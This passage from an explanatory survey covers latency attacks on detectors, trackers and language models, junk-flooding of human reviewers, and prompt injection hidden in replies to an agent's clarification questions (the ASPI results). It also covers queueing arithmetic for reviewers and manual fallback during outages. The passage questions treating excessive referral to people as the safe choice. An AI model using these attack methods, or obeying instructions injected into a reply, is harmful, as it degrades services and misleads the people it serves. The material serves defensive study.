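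An attacker may be able to choose which stage to slow. In systems where several models pass work to one another, an attack called AESOP searched for the route through the system that required the most computation. It increased computation by up to 2,407 times, compared with 117 times for the strongest attack on a single model.

### How far an attacker can slow a system

Every stage has a limit on the work it can do for one input. If the slowdown at that limit is below the threshold in the second formula, no attack on that stage alone can cause a missed deadline.

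In language models, the ceiling is usually the limit on output length. If a translation model normally writes 25 tokens and has a limit of 500, an attack can make its output at most 20 times as long. With a lower limit, the same attack on the same model would appear weaker. Operators often leave this limit high. Of 1,455 public translation models that one research team checked, 1,370 had limits of 500 to 600 tokens, far above the length of typical translations.

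*TrackFlood* (2026) tests whether slowdown attacks still work on systems with newer detectors that don't need a box filter. The attack slowed the tracker instead, while detector time stayed within 1% of normal. When the attack could change each pixel's colour values by at most 8 steps out of 255, the system using ByteTrack became 1.09 to 1.47 times slower and missed none of its 33 ms deadlines. With changes of up to 32 steps, which are easier to see, a system using another tracker became as much as 13.54 times slower and missed every deadline.

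EVADE, the main independent check of latency attacks, found that many of them have little practical effect. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit presented it in 2025, and Gu and colleagues discuss it at length. It tested four published attacks on the box filter, including Phantom Sponges, against 15 models from YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, with three image collections and three defences.

The attacks did not carry over between YOLO versions, or between larger and smaller models, so an attacker would have to know exactly which model a system used. Two of the attacks use a single pattern meant to work on many images, but these patterns failed on a different image collection, even when both collections showed road scenes. Each of the three defences also removed the attacks' effect on the number of boxes that came out of the filter.

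EVADE timed the filter with different numbers of boxes on seven kinds of hardware, then checked whether a detector could produce enough boxes to cause a harmful delay. YOLOv5 passes at most 25,000 boxes to the filter and YOLOv8 at most 8,000. On a graphics chip, the filter could not exceed the paper's time limits of 100 to 500 ms. On an ordinary processor, filtering could take up to two seconds with YOLOv5 but stayed under half a second with YOLOv8.

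The survey makes a fair objection to one of the three defences, which lowers the maximum number of objects the detector reports from 300 to 10. The software applies this maximum after the filter has finished comparing boxes, so the filter may take just as long as before. A maximum of 10 would also leave out real cars and pedestrians on a busy street.

There is still a strong case that attacks on the box filter are not a serious threat, at least when a modern detector runs on a graphics chip. *Overload* (2023), which introduced one of the four attacks, acknowledges that such attacks may seem impractical but does not examine whether they are. EVADE did not test attacks on trackers, such as SlowTrack, or attacks on language models and agents. Gu and colleagues found only isolated attempts to reproduce results outside the box-filter family. One of these could not reproduce the original findings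 on image classifiers for sponge examples, the attack that started this line of research.

### When a limit turns delay into lost work

Operators can reduce the maximum computation time by limiting the number of boxes, tokens or tool calls. Such a limit works even if nobody recognises an attack, but it also affects legitimate inputs that need more than it allows. The system may cut off a long answer, drop a frame or refuse a request, and none of these will appear as delay in a log of response times.

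AESOP tested its attack on a system with realistic limits on its queues and on the results it would accept. Under attack, the system could either keep all of its data and slow from 0.578 inputs a second to 0.006 (about one every three minutes), or keep up its speed by discarding 96.7% of the data. The second option would look better if only speed were measured.

*TrackFlood* found a milder version of the same problem. A limit on the objects entering the tracker brought total time back to within 1% of normal for one detector, but it let through only 42% of that detector's genuine detections.

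*Can't Slow me Down* (2024) instead trained detectors on attacked images. According to Gu and colleagues, this raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second on a small computer board. For a system that handles one frame at a time, the time per frame falls from about 77 ms to 23 ms, which meets a 33 ms deadline. But training doesn't guarantee a maximum time per frame, so a new attack might still slow the detector down.

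### Delay that builds up or spreads to other users

The two formulas treat each input separately, but a slow input can also affect later ones. A tracker that accepts 500 objects per frame and keeps a record of each object for 30 frames after it disappears could accumulate as many as 15,000 records. The tracker would become slower and slower as the records built up, even though no frame exceeded the limit of 500.

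In a later test of SlowTrack on different hardware, the average number of tracked objects rose from 20.5 to 1,677.7, and tracking time rose from 3.27 ms to 139.90 ms. This roughly 43-fold slowdown was far smaller than the average in the original paper, but still enough to miss every 50 ms deadline. A standard tracking accuracy score also fell from 57.19 to 1.08, so an operator who monitored accuracy would have noticed this attack.

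A defence called TrackShield, which limits how many objects the tracker tries to match, reduced tracking time in the same test to 6.27 ms and the deadline-miss rate to 0.7%. The tracking results would have reached the car on time, but they would have been unreliable because TrackShield did not restore accuracy.

Delay can also spread to people who have nothing to do with the attack. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied image recognition split between a device and a cloud service. (Zonghua Gu led both this study and the survey.) A small model on the device answers in about 1.3 ms. If its two most likely answers are too close together, the device sends the image to a larger cloud model, which takes about 27.4 ms. Small changes to the images made the device's model less certain, which raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%. The attacker sent no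 more requests, but each one created 2.16 times as much cloud work on average.

How much this matters depends on how busy the cloud service already is. In the main case, devices handle 50 requests a second and the cloud can process about 36.5. Normally about 23 of the 50 reach the cloud, keeping it busy 63% of the time. If half of all requests come from the attacker, the cloud receives 36.5 a second and has no spare capacity.

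Waiting times rise steeply before that point. In a simple textbook model of a queue, with ρ for the share of time the service is busy and μ for the number of requests it can process per second, the formula is:

average wait = ρ ÷ [μ × (1 − ρ)]

The average wait in this example is about 47 ms when the service is 63% busy, 250 ms at 90% and 2.7 seconds at 99%. Doubling demand does little harm to a service that is mostly idle but can bring a busy one almost to a standstill. The same is true of queues for human reviewers, who work far more slowly than a cloud model.

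GateDrain used a more realistic queue, which held 64 requests and rejected any more that arrived. In its main case, the attack multiplied other users' 99th-percentile latency by 10.46. The paper stresses that this is "not a universal multiplier", and across four arrival patterns the figure ranged from 2.26 to 12.8. In all four, the slowest requests took 1.6 to 1.7 seconds under attack, about as long as the cloud model needs to work through a full queue. The multipliers differ mainly because the slowest requests took much longer in some patterns than in others before the attack. For a user with a one-second deadline, all four attacks would be about equally bad.

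The researchers' defence limits how many images from users who have not logged in can enter the cloud queue. In a test where the attacker used many identities, an overall limit on these images reduced the 99th-percentile latency of legitimate users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 ms. But the service turned away 52.1% of legitimate cloud requests from users who had not logged in, up from 2.8%. Those users got the small model's answer instead, and estimated accuracy across all legitimate users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

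### What happens to a late result

The harm from a missed deadline depends on what the system does next. A video service may skip a frame without anyone noticing, but a car that keeps moving on old information may hit something.

Ma and colleagues tested this on Baidu Apollo, a full self-driving system, in a driving simulator. In one scenario another vehicle changed lanes, and in the other the car came to a junction with a stop sign. Their attack, SlowTrack, led to crashes in 95% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for two earlier attacks on the box filter. There were no crashes without an attack.

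With the SORT tracker, longer delays came with more crashes. The three attacks had produced delays of 199, 411 and 1,082 ms in the timing tests, and the car crashed in 3, 7 and 19 of 20 runs, respectively. The pattern did not hold across trackers. Phantom Sponges had delayed BoT-SORT by about 2.5 seconds, but the car crashed in only 9 of 20 runs.

The exact crash rates deserve caution because they come from ten runs for each combination of tracker, attack and scenario. Ma and colleagues also added the delay to the simulator using earlier timing results, instead of showing the simulated car an attacked scene. SlowTrack requires full knowledge of the detection model, and they say it is unclear whether the attack would work on a real road.

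*SlowPerception* (2024) comes closer to road conditions. It used a projector to create false objects in the scene and filmed the result from a vehicle's point of view. Latency averaged 2.5 seconds, with 99% coming from the tracker and 1% from the box filter. This fits with EVADE's finding that the filter alone is rarely a serious problem. Here too the delay was real, but the reported 97% collision rate comes from a simulator.

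Gu and colleagues point out that a car could instead make a safe stop when its camera data arrive too late. The same delay would then leave passengers stuck at the roadside but unhurt. To measure the effects of a latency attack, an operator therefore has to test it with this fallback switched on.

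## How degraded AI creates work for people

GateDrain made a small model less certain, and the device then passed nearly every image to a larger one. In many organisations, uncertain cases go to a person instead. Reviewers get more cases when an AI system becomes less sure of its answers, and also when an operator stops trusting the system and orders extra checks. They can't work much faster without being less careful, so a queue forms.

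People can lose trust in an AI system even when its advice is correct. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes an imaginary airport where an AI system recommends the order in which aircraft should land. If the recommendation keeps changing, or the controller can't understand it in time, the controller has wasted time reading it and still has to work out the order. If this happens often enough, the controller may ignore the system or follow its advice without understanding it. Because the example is invented, it shows how controllers could lose time but doesn't measure how much they would lose.

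### The queue in front of the reviewers

Suppose that cases reach the reviewers at an average rate of λ an hour and that the reviewers can clear μ an hour. A new referral finds, on average, L cases already there. Each of those takes 1/μ hours to clear, and so does the new one. Its average time in the system, from referral to decision, is therefore:

W = (L + 1) ÷ μ

Little's law, a general result about queues, links the number of cases present to the time each one stays: L = λW. If 15 cases arrive an hour and each stays a fifth of an hour, three are there on average. Putting λW in place of L gives μW = λW + 1, and so:

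average time in the system = 1 ÷ (μ − λ) = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

The formula for the cloud queue in the previous section covered only the wait. This formula also includes the time someone spends working on the case.

On the 80-case desk, the reviewers can clear 20 cases an hour.

| Referrals per hour | Share of all arrivals | Average time in the system | Average number of cases there |
|---|---|---|---|
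| 10 | 12.5% | 6 minutes | 1 |
| 15 | 18.75% | 12 minutes | 3 |
| 17 | 21.25% | 20 minutes | 5.7 |
| 19 | 23.75% | 60 minutes | 19 |

When referrals rise from 15 to 19 an hour, the agent passes on only five more cases in every hundred, but the delay becomes five times as long. A manager tracking the referral rate would see a small change. At 20 or more referrals an hour, the formula no longer applies because the queue never reaches a stable length. At 24 an hour, the queue grows by four cases every hour and reaches 32 by the end of an eight-hour shift.

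The formula assumes that cases arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which many cases are quick and a few are very slow. This distribution lets the derivation treat a half-finished case as if it still needed the full average time. The formula also assumes that the reviewers act as a single server that takes cases in order, and that nobody withdraws a case.

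Real desks break most of these assumptions, but delays still rise steeply as a desk nears capacity. If the desk has four reviewers who each clear five cases an hour, the standard formula for several servers gives an average time per case, including the wait, of about 18 minutes at 15 referrals an hour and 65 minutes at 19. Short surges add less delay than either formula implies, because a queue this close to capacity takes many shifts to reach its long-run average.

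The assumption that cases reach reviewers independently is the one most likely to fail when an AI system degrades. A faulty update, or a new invoice layout from a large supplier, makes many cases doubtful at once. These cases reach reviewers in a burst, which creates a longer queue than the same number spread over the day.

### Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed, and the car waits for the reply.

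Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published soon afterwards, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It acknowledges that the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests and a backlog, and that slow replies added to congestion. Waymo had set the confirmation rule early on as a precaution and found that it worked in smaller outages.

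In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that some traffic signals had failed by noon but that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests rose far above their usual volume and replies slowed. Some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

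Queueing theory predicts a long quiet period followed by a sudden backlog when a large team shares one queue. While anyone is free, a new request gets an immediate reply, so response times barely change until nearly everyone is busy. Waymo has not published the reply times or staffing figures that would show whether this happened.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area, and the company logged 1,593 stops there of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve the rest. The total overstates the effect of the confirmation backlog because, as Waymo points out, it includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion and erratic drivers. The backlog and congestion may also have made each other worse, since a car waiting for a reply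 holds up traffic and traffic causes more stops.

Much of the extra work fell on people outside Waymo. In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed jointly with the emergency services, the agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes. The city estimates that they spent a large majority of that time on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes.

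A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire. One public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

The confirmation queue didn't cause all of this. At around 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, firefighters had to move a Waymo car that was blocking the burning substation. SFMTA also says that its records can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m. Waymo had stopped taking passengers by then, but the cars already on the road still had to return to base.

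Waymo's later changes mainly reduce the number of requests. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they ask for confirmation less often. This lowers arrivals in the formula. Waymo also has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, which gives staff more time to act before arrivals reach capacity. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that it had also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

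Waymo would not tell the hearing its ratio of remote staff to cars, though its *Advice, not control* (2026) had given worldwide totals two weeks earlier. About 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each car needed one minute of help an hour, the assistants would be busy about 72% of the time. If each needed two minutes, they could not keep up. Nobody outside the company knows how much help the cars actually need. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven developers of self-driving vehicles, found that all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff step in.

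Under rules since set out in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and, when emergency officials close off an area, direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. They must also report vehicles that become immobilised. These rules would have shortened the dispatchers' time on hold, but they deal less directly with the original delay, the wait for Waymo's staff to confirm that a car could go.

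San Francisco asked the California Public Utilities Commission to take up disaster planning early in its own review of the rules. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, instead deals with permits, exemptions, airports and other administrative matters.

Shorter queues won't free every stranded car. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

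### When software decides who waits

Dealing with urgent problems first helps only if the system can tell which ones are urgent. In radiology, hospitals use software that checks scans for signs of a time-critical condition, such as bleeding in the brain, and moves suspicious ones up the radiologist's list. In *Applying Queueing Theory to Evaluate Wait-Time-Savings of Triage Algorithms* (2024), Thompson and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calculate how much such software shortens the average wait of patients who have the condition, for different levels of accuracy, caseload and staffing.

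Their models allow for several radiologists and several levels of priority. A simpler version with one radiologist is enough to show how the parts fit together. Suppose that scans arrive at random, that reading times follow the same distribution as before, and that the radiologist finishes the current scan before taking the next. Let W be the average wait without the software, ρ the share of time the radiologist is busy, s the software's sensitivity (the share of urgent scans it flags) and q the share of all scans it flags. Then:

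average time saved per urgent patient = W × ρ(s − q) ÷ (1 − ρq)

The time saved depends on the gap between s and q. Software that flags every scan has a sensitivity of 100% but saves no time, because no patient moves ahead of another. If the software flags urgent scans less often than harmless ones, urgent patients wait longer than they would without it.

In the table, one scan in ten is urgent, and a scan takes ten minutes to read on average. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-urgent scans that the software flags.

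| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Radiologist busy | Urgent patients' wait without software | Their average wait with it | Wait if the software misses them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 80% | 40 min | 13 min | 47 min |
| 60% | 10% | 80% | 40 min | 24 min | 45 min |
| 90% | 50% | 80% | 40 min | 20 min | 70 min |
| 90% | 10% | 40% | 6.7 min | 4.6 min | 7.2 min |

Good software saves 27 minutes in the busy department and two minutes in the quiet one. Thompson and colleagues likewise found that it helps most where staff are few and busy. A hospital that tested an update during a quiet week could therefore miss a loss of accuracy that would cause long delays for patients in a busy one.

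Missed urgent cases and false alarms do different harm. When sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%, more urgent patients end up at the back of the list, and the average time saved for urgent patients drops from 27 minutes to 16. When false alarms rise from 10% to 50%, the average is still 20 minutes, but it doesn't show that an urgent patient the software misses now waits 70 minutes, half an hour longer than with no software.

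None of this changes the average wait across all patients, which stays at 40 minutes in the busy department. The software moves waiting time from one patient to another, and it may add some if radiologists have to open alerts and dismiss the false ones. One extra minute per scan would keep the radiologist busy 88% of the time instead of 80% and double the average wait to about 81 minutes.

### Flooding reviewers with junk

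Attackers can deliberately cause false alarms. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One entry describes attackers who feed a system junk so that it reports more detections and analysts waste time checking and correcting them. The same entry appears in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, as *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*. (Chaff is the metal foil that aircraft drop to fill a radar screen with false echoes.) The entry also covers AI agents, which an attacker can flood with trivial events or with actions that need a person's approval.

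RAND's researchers saw the same danger in decoys that would swamp the people reviewing drone footage. Neither they nor MITRE put a figure on the lost time, but the queueing formula gives a rough estimate. If the 80-case desk receives 15 genuine referrals an hour, four junk ones bring the total to 19. With four reviewers who spend 12 minutes on each case, the junk takes up 48 person-minutes an hour. Under the simple formula, each genuine case also takes 48 minutes longer, so the claimants and suppliers behind each hour's referrals wait a combined 720 minutes more.

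Each extra junk case does more harm when reviewers are already busy. Going from 10 referrals an hour to 11 adds less than a minute to the average time, while going from 18 to 19 adds half an hour. An attacker therefore gains most by choosing a day when reviewers already have a heavy load.

Operators can group similar alerts, limit how many referrals one sender can cause, or put low-risk items in a separate queue. Each measure depends on telling junk from genuine cases, so it has the same weakness as the radiology software. A genuine case put in the wrong group may wait a very long time. GateDrain's defence similarly disadvantaged legitimate users who had not logged in.

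Another ATLAS entry, *Erode AI Model Integrity* in MITRE D3FEND, describes a slower attack, in which the attacker keeps degrading the model's performance until people lose confidence in it. The organisation then spends time and money trying to repair the system while its staff do the system's work by hand. On the 80-case desk, staff could then clear only 40 cases an hour instead of 80, even if the agent still got most of them right.

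### Measuring workload

The most direct measure of workload is person-minutes per finished case. At 15 referrals an hour and 12 minutes each, the four reviewers work 180 of their 240 available minutes. Across all 80 cases, that is 2.25 person-minutes a case. At 19 referrals an hour it is 2.85, an increase of 27%. Person-minutes measure the staff time the operator pays for, but they leave out the time cases spend waiting. As referrals rise from 15 to 19 an hour, the average time from referral to decision rises by a factor of 3.6 to 5, depending on which of the two queueing formulas applies.

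Person-minutes don't measure how hard the work is. Ten minutes spent untangling a contradictory claim count the same as ten minutes of routine checks. If reviewers under pressure start to skim, person-minutes per case will fall, and a manager may read that as an improvement.

Ratings by the workers themselves pick up some of this strain. The best-known method is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate six things on scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. In the original version they also compare the six in pairs and pick the one that contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, and the number of times a person picks each item becomes its weight:

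overall workload = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

Suppose a surge in referrals raises a reviewer's time-pressure rating from 30 to 90 and changes nothing else. If the reviewer chose time pressure in all five of its comparisons, the overall score rises by 20 points. Many researchers use a simpler version that averages the six ratings without weights, and in that version the score rises by 10. Two studies can therefore report different changes for the same experience, so a report should state which version it used.

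NASA-TLX workload ratings depend on people's memory and personal standards. A rating given at the end of a shift may hide a terrible half-hour, and two people can rate the same work quite differently. The ratings are also a poor guide to the quality of the work, because a reviewer who has begun approving everything may feel little strain and report a low workload.

Experimenters can measure workload by giving people a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. If people respond more slowly or miss more lights, the main task has probably left them less attention to spare. This method can reveal strain before the main work suffers, and it doesn't rely on anyone's memory. But the secondary task adds work, and some people will neglect the main task to protect their score on it, so the method suits a simulator much better than a live emergency desk.

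All three methods cover only the people the tester chose to observe. If Waymo had counted only its own assistants' minutes on December 20, it would have left out the 156 minutes the city's dispatchers spent on the phone. A test of a system that works in public has to include people like these dispatchers too.

### Is referral the safe choice?

Designers often treat referral as the cautious option, and for a single case it usually is. A person may know something the system doesn't, and a short delay does less harm than an irreversible mistake. Waymo's confirmation rule made sense for one car at a dark junction but caused trouble when many cars followed it on the same evening.

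Referral reduces errors only if the reviewers catch them. In a hypothetical example, the agent on the 80-case desk refers its 15 least certain cases each hour, and its proposed answer is wrong in three of them (20%). Reviewers with time to think catch 90% of these errors, leaving 0.3 an hour uncaught. The agent could also refer the next four least certain cases, of which 5% are wrong. If it doesn't, those cases add 0.2 uncaught errors an hour, for a total of 0.5. If it does, and the heavier load cuts the reviewers' catch rate to 70%, the total nearly doubles to 0.96. The extra referrals help only if the reviewers still catch more than about 84% of the errors in the cases they receive.

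People who see too many warnings stop acting on them, though how far catch rates fall varies between workplaces. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably right, since a lot of alerts had no bearing on the patient, but being right also builds the habit of dismissing alerts without studying them. Somebody who has correctly dismissed fifty alerts has little reason to study the next one, and the same is true of a reviewer who has correctly approved fifty of an agent's requests.

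Errors are harder to spot when they are rare, even for people who are trying to find them. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. If an agent refers many harmless cases, or an attacker floods the queue with them, reviewers will therefore take longer to reach the remaining errors and be more likely to miss them. The volunteers were not professional reviewers, so the exact figures may not carry over to a claims desk.

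A reviewer can also turn a correct action into a wrong one. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that stopped on January 12, 2026, for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car's software sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the mistake was not unique to remote assistance.

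Investigators have not yet determined the cause, and nothing in the preliminary report suggests that the remote assistant was tired or overloaded. But all seven companies told Senator Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and this case weakens that assurance because the car followed it. The exchange would have looked like a success in a log of response times, since the car got its answer and moved on.

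Referral can open a new route for attackers as well. Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *ASPI*, took tasks from AgentDojo and removed one necessary detail from each, such as a date or a recipient, so that the agent had to ask for it. They put the attacker's instruction in the reply, next to the missing detail. In the comparison runs, the agent had complete instructions from the start and came across the same attack in material that its tools returned. The benchmark has 728 such pairs of task and attack, and the researchers ran it on ten models. They give these figures for three of them:

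| Model | Attack success with complete instructions | Attack success when the agent had to ask |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% |

A test that always gave the agent complete instructions would have rated the first two models as fairly safe. Those models are no longer the strongest available, but any agent that asks for missing details has to accept a reply from some source.

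The comparison changes both whether the agent is waiting for an answer and how the attack reaches it. When Sehwag and colleagues separated these factors, delivering the attack through the reply raised its success rate across the models, while waiting alone had mixed effects. The main weakness is therefore that the agent trusts an answer it has asked for. To exploit this, an attacker must get text into that answer, which could happen on the 80-case desk if a reviewer answered the agent's question by pasting in an email from a supplier.

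An agent that never asks for clarification isn't safe either. *AutoDojo* found that open-ended requests make an agent easier to attack. A good answer to a question removes that ambiguity, but the benefit of asking depends on who can write in the reply. Filters help only a little; one that scanned incoming messages for injected instructions reduced the attack success rate against Gemini-3-Flash from 35.7% to 27.0%. Letting reviewers pick from a list of known suppliers or dates, instead of pasting in free text, would give an attacker much less opportunity to insert instructions.

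## Falling back to manual work and recovering

When the 80-case desk falls back to manual work, the time and tempo it loses depend on how well staff do the job by hand, how quickly they switch, and how much spare capacity the desk has once the agent is back.

### From onset to a cleared backlog

The table follows a hypothetical four-hour outage at the desk. Nobody works on any cases until the fallback is ready.

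| Time | Stage reached | What happens | Cases waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Onset | The agent stops | 0 |
| 9:20 | Detection | A clerk notices that no decisions are coming out | 27 |
| 9:30 | Decision | The manager tells everyone to work by hand | 40 |
| 10:00 | End of switching | Staff have the forms and files they need, and manual running begins | 80 |
| 13:00 | Restoration | The agent is working again and staff trust it | 200 |
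| 23:00 | Recovery | The desk has cleared its backlog | 0 |

The agent was down for four hours, but recovery took 14 hours. A tool that monitored only the server would have recorded four hours.

People take longer to detect a failure and decide to switch to a fallback when only part of a system fails. *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) describes an unplanned eight-hour failure of the record system in a London intensive care unit. Staff could open an offline copy of patients' charts on any networked computer if a server failed, or print the charts from designated backup machines if the whole network failed. They had to know what had failed to choose the right fallback, but the network was dropping out only in some places, which delayed the diagnosis. People may take far longer to detect a failure in an AI agent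 that keeps replying but gives wrong answers.

Restoring systems can take just as long. Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime*, studied an American hospital after a 2016 attack by ransomware, software that locks an organisation's computers until it pays. All systems were down for about 48 hours, and IT staff then brought them back one at a time over another 48. The laboratory worked by hand until the whole network was running again, almost four days after the systems went down.

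### Calculating the backlog

The arithmetic is simplest if the desk switches to manual work at once. For four hours, staff clear 40 cases an hour while 80 arrive, which leaves 160 waiting. The agent then returns and handles 100 an hour, 20 more than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes another eight hours. The number of waiting cases rises steadily from zero to 160 and then falls steadily back to zero. The area under that line is the total delay:

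½ × 160 cases × 12 hours = 960 case-hours

Since 960 cases arrive in those 12 hours, the average delay is one hour per case. Two-thirds of the total delay, 640 case-hours, builds up after the agent is back. If staff take cases in the order they arrive, the longest delay is two hours, for a case that arrives halfway through the outage.

In general, where the number of arrivals per hour stays constant:

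backlog = (arrivals per hour − cases cleared by hand per hour) × hours of manual work

hours to clear it = backlog ÷ spare capacity per hour

average delay = backlog ÷ (2 × arrivals per hour)

The next table changes one condition of the four-hour outage at a time.

| Outage | Backlog | Hours to clear it | Total delay | Average delay per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four hours by hand | 160 | 8 | 960 case-hours | 1 hour |
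| No work in the first hour | 200 | 10 | 1,460 case-hours | 1.3 hours |
| Staff clear only 30 an hour | 200 | 10 | 1,400 case-hours | 1.25 hours |
| Spare capacity afterwards is only 10 an hour | 160 | 16 | 1,600 case-hours | 1 hour |
| Eight hours by hand | 320 | 16 | 3,840 case-hours | 2 hours |

An outage that lasts twice as long causes four times as much total delay, because the backlog is twice as large and takes twice as long to build up and clear. Halving the spare capacity also adds a lot of total delay, but the average delay per affected case doesn't change because more cases are affected. An operator that reports only the average would miss this increase, so it should also report the total.

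The eight-hour estimate for clearing the backlog is optimistic because it assumes that the reviewers can keep up with referrals when the agent processes 100 cases an hour. If the agent refers 22% of cases, the reviewers receive 17.6 an hour on a normal day and 22 when the agent works at full speed, but they can clear only 20. This limits the desk to about 91 cases an hour, so clearing the backlog takes nearly 15 hours.

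The calculation also assumes that the desk never closes. If it were open eight hours a day and the agent failed at opening time, 80 cases would still be waiting at closing time. Leaving them for the sixteen hours overnight would add 1,280 case-hours, more than the rest of the disruption combined.

### The resilience triangle

Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed a similar calculation in 2003 to measure how well communities withstand earthquakes. If Q(t) is the performance of a water network, for example, at time t as a percentage of normal, and the disruption lasts from t₀ to t₁, then:

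loss of resilience = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from t₀ to t₁

An earthquake damages a network of pipes suddenly and repairs take time, so a graph of performance drops sharply and then climbs back. The gap between this line and normal performance is roughly a triangle, which engineers call the resilience triangle. A network that falls to 40% of normal and recovers steadily over ten days loses ½ × 60% × 10 days, or the equivalent of three days of normal service. Stronger pipes would reduce the triangle's height, and faster repairs would reduce its width.

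The result depends on what the analyst uses as Q. If Q is the number of cases the desk completes per hour, performance is 50% of normal for four hours, a loss of two hours' output, or 160 cases. This calculation stops when the agent returns, so it omits the eight hours spent clearing the backlog. If the analyst includes those hours, they might count as 125% performance, since the desk is completing 100 cases an hour rather than 80. The extra 25% over eight hours then cancels out the loss, and the disruption scores zero. For a service with a queue, it is better to measure the area under the graph of waiting cases over time, as in the calculation of 960 case-hours.

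### Hospitals without their record systems

Hospitals have had to plan for computer outages, and researchers have measured the effects of these outages. Most of the systems studied stored and passed on information but did not make decisions, so the figures are only a rough guide to the effects of losing an AI agent. But hospital staff face the same change from automated to manual work.

Larsen and colleagues compared the laboratory's surviving paper records from the 2016 attack with electronic records from the same period a year earlier. They looked at 15 tests that the emergency department often orders. Average turnaround was 20 minutes, or 62%, longer during the attack. A common blood count took eight minutes longer, and a magnesium test took 36 minutes longer.

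These figures are almost certainly too low. The paper records stopped when the analyser finished a test and printed the result. Staff then had to read every report to find the critical ones, phone or tell the doctor about those, and fax or carry the rest, and they rarely wrote down when they did so. Hospital employees told the researchers that the delays lasted hours. Staff interviewed in *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, a study of another major hospital IT breakdown, described waits of six to eight hours for blood tests. There were also only five to 47 records from the attack for each type of test.

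The laboratory could normally process about 6,000 tests an hour, and only 15% of them needed any manual work. Larsen and colleagues conclude that no hospital could employ enough people to run such a laboratory entirely by hand. Yet doctors and nurses kept ordering the usual range of tests, because many didn't realise how much of the laboratory's work had become manual. A fallback for a highly automated process therefore needs a way to reduce incoming work as well as extra people. At the 80-case desk, that could mean asking suppliers to hold back routine invoices.

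Three Swedish emergency departments lost access to the same record system in November 2017, and the effects varied widely. Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms had arranged to survey staff workload around a planned update, but the update failed and the system was down for a total of 96 hours (*Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*, 2019).

| Hospital | Replacement for the electronic patient list | Extra staff | Median stay | Share of staff ratings showing high workload |
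|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linköping | Shared spreadsheet | A doctor and two nursing staff | 3 h 56 min to 4 h 15 min | 28.5% to 38.4% |
| Norrköping | None | One doctor in the daytime | 3 h 34 min to 4 h 50 min | Too busy to measure |
| Motala | Whiteboard | One doctor in the daytime, to assess new arrivals | 2 h 47 min to 2 h 51 min | 22.9% to 41.0% |

In Norrköping, patients stayed 76 minutes longer, and the number of patients per bed more than doubled although arrivals did not increase. Wretborn and colleagues suspect that the missing patient list contributed. They could not test this because they studied only three hospitals, which also differed in size and layout. Staff had known about the planned part of the downtime for over a month, so a sudden failure might have been worse.

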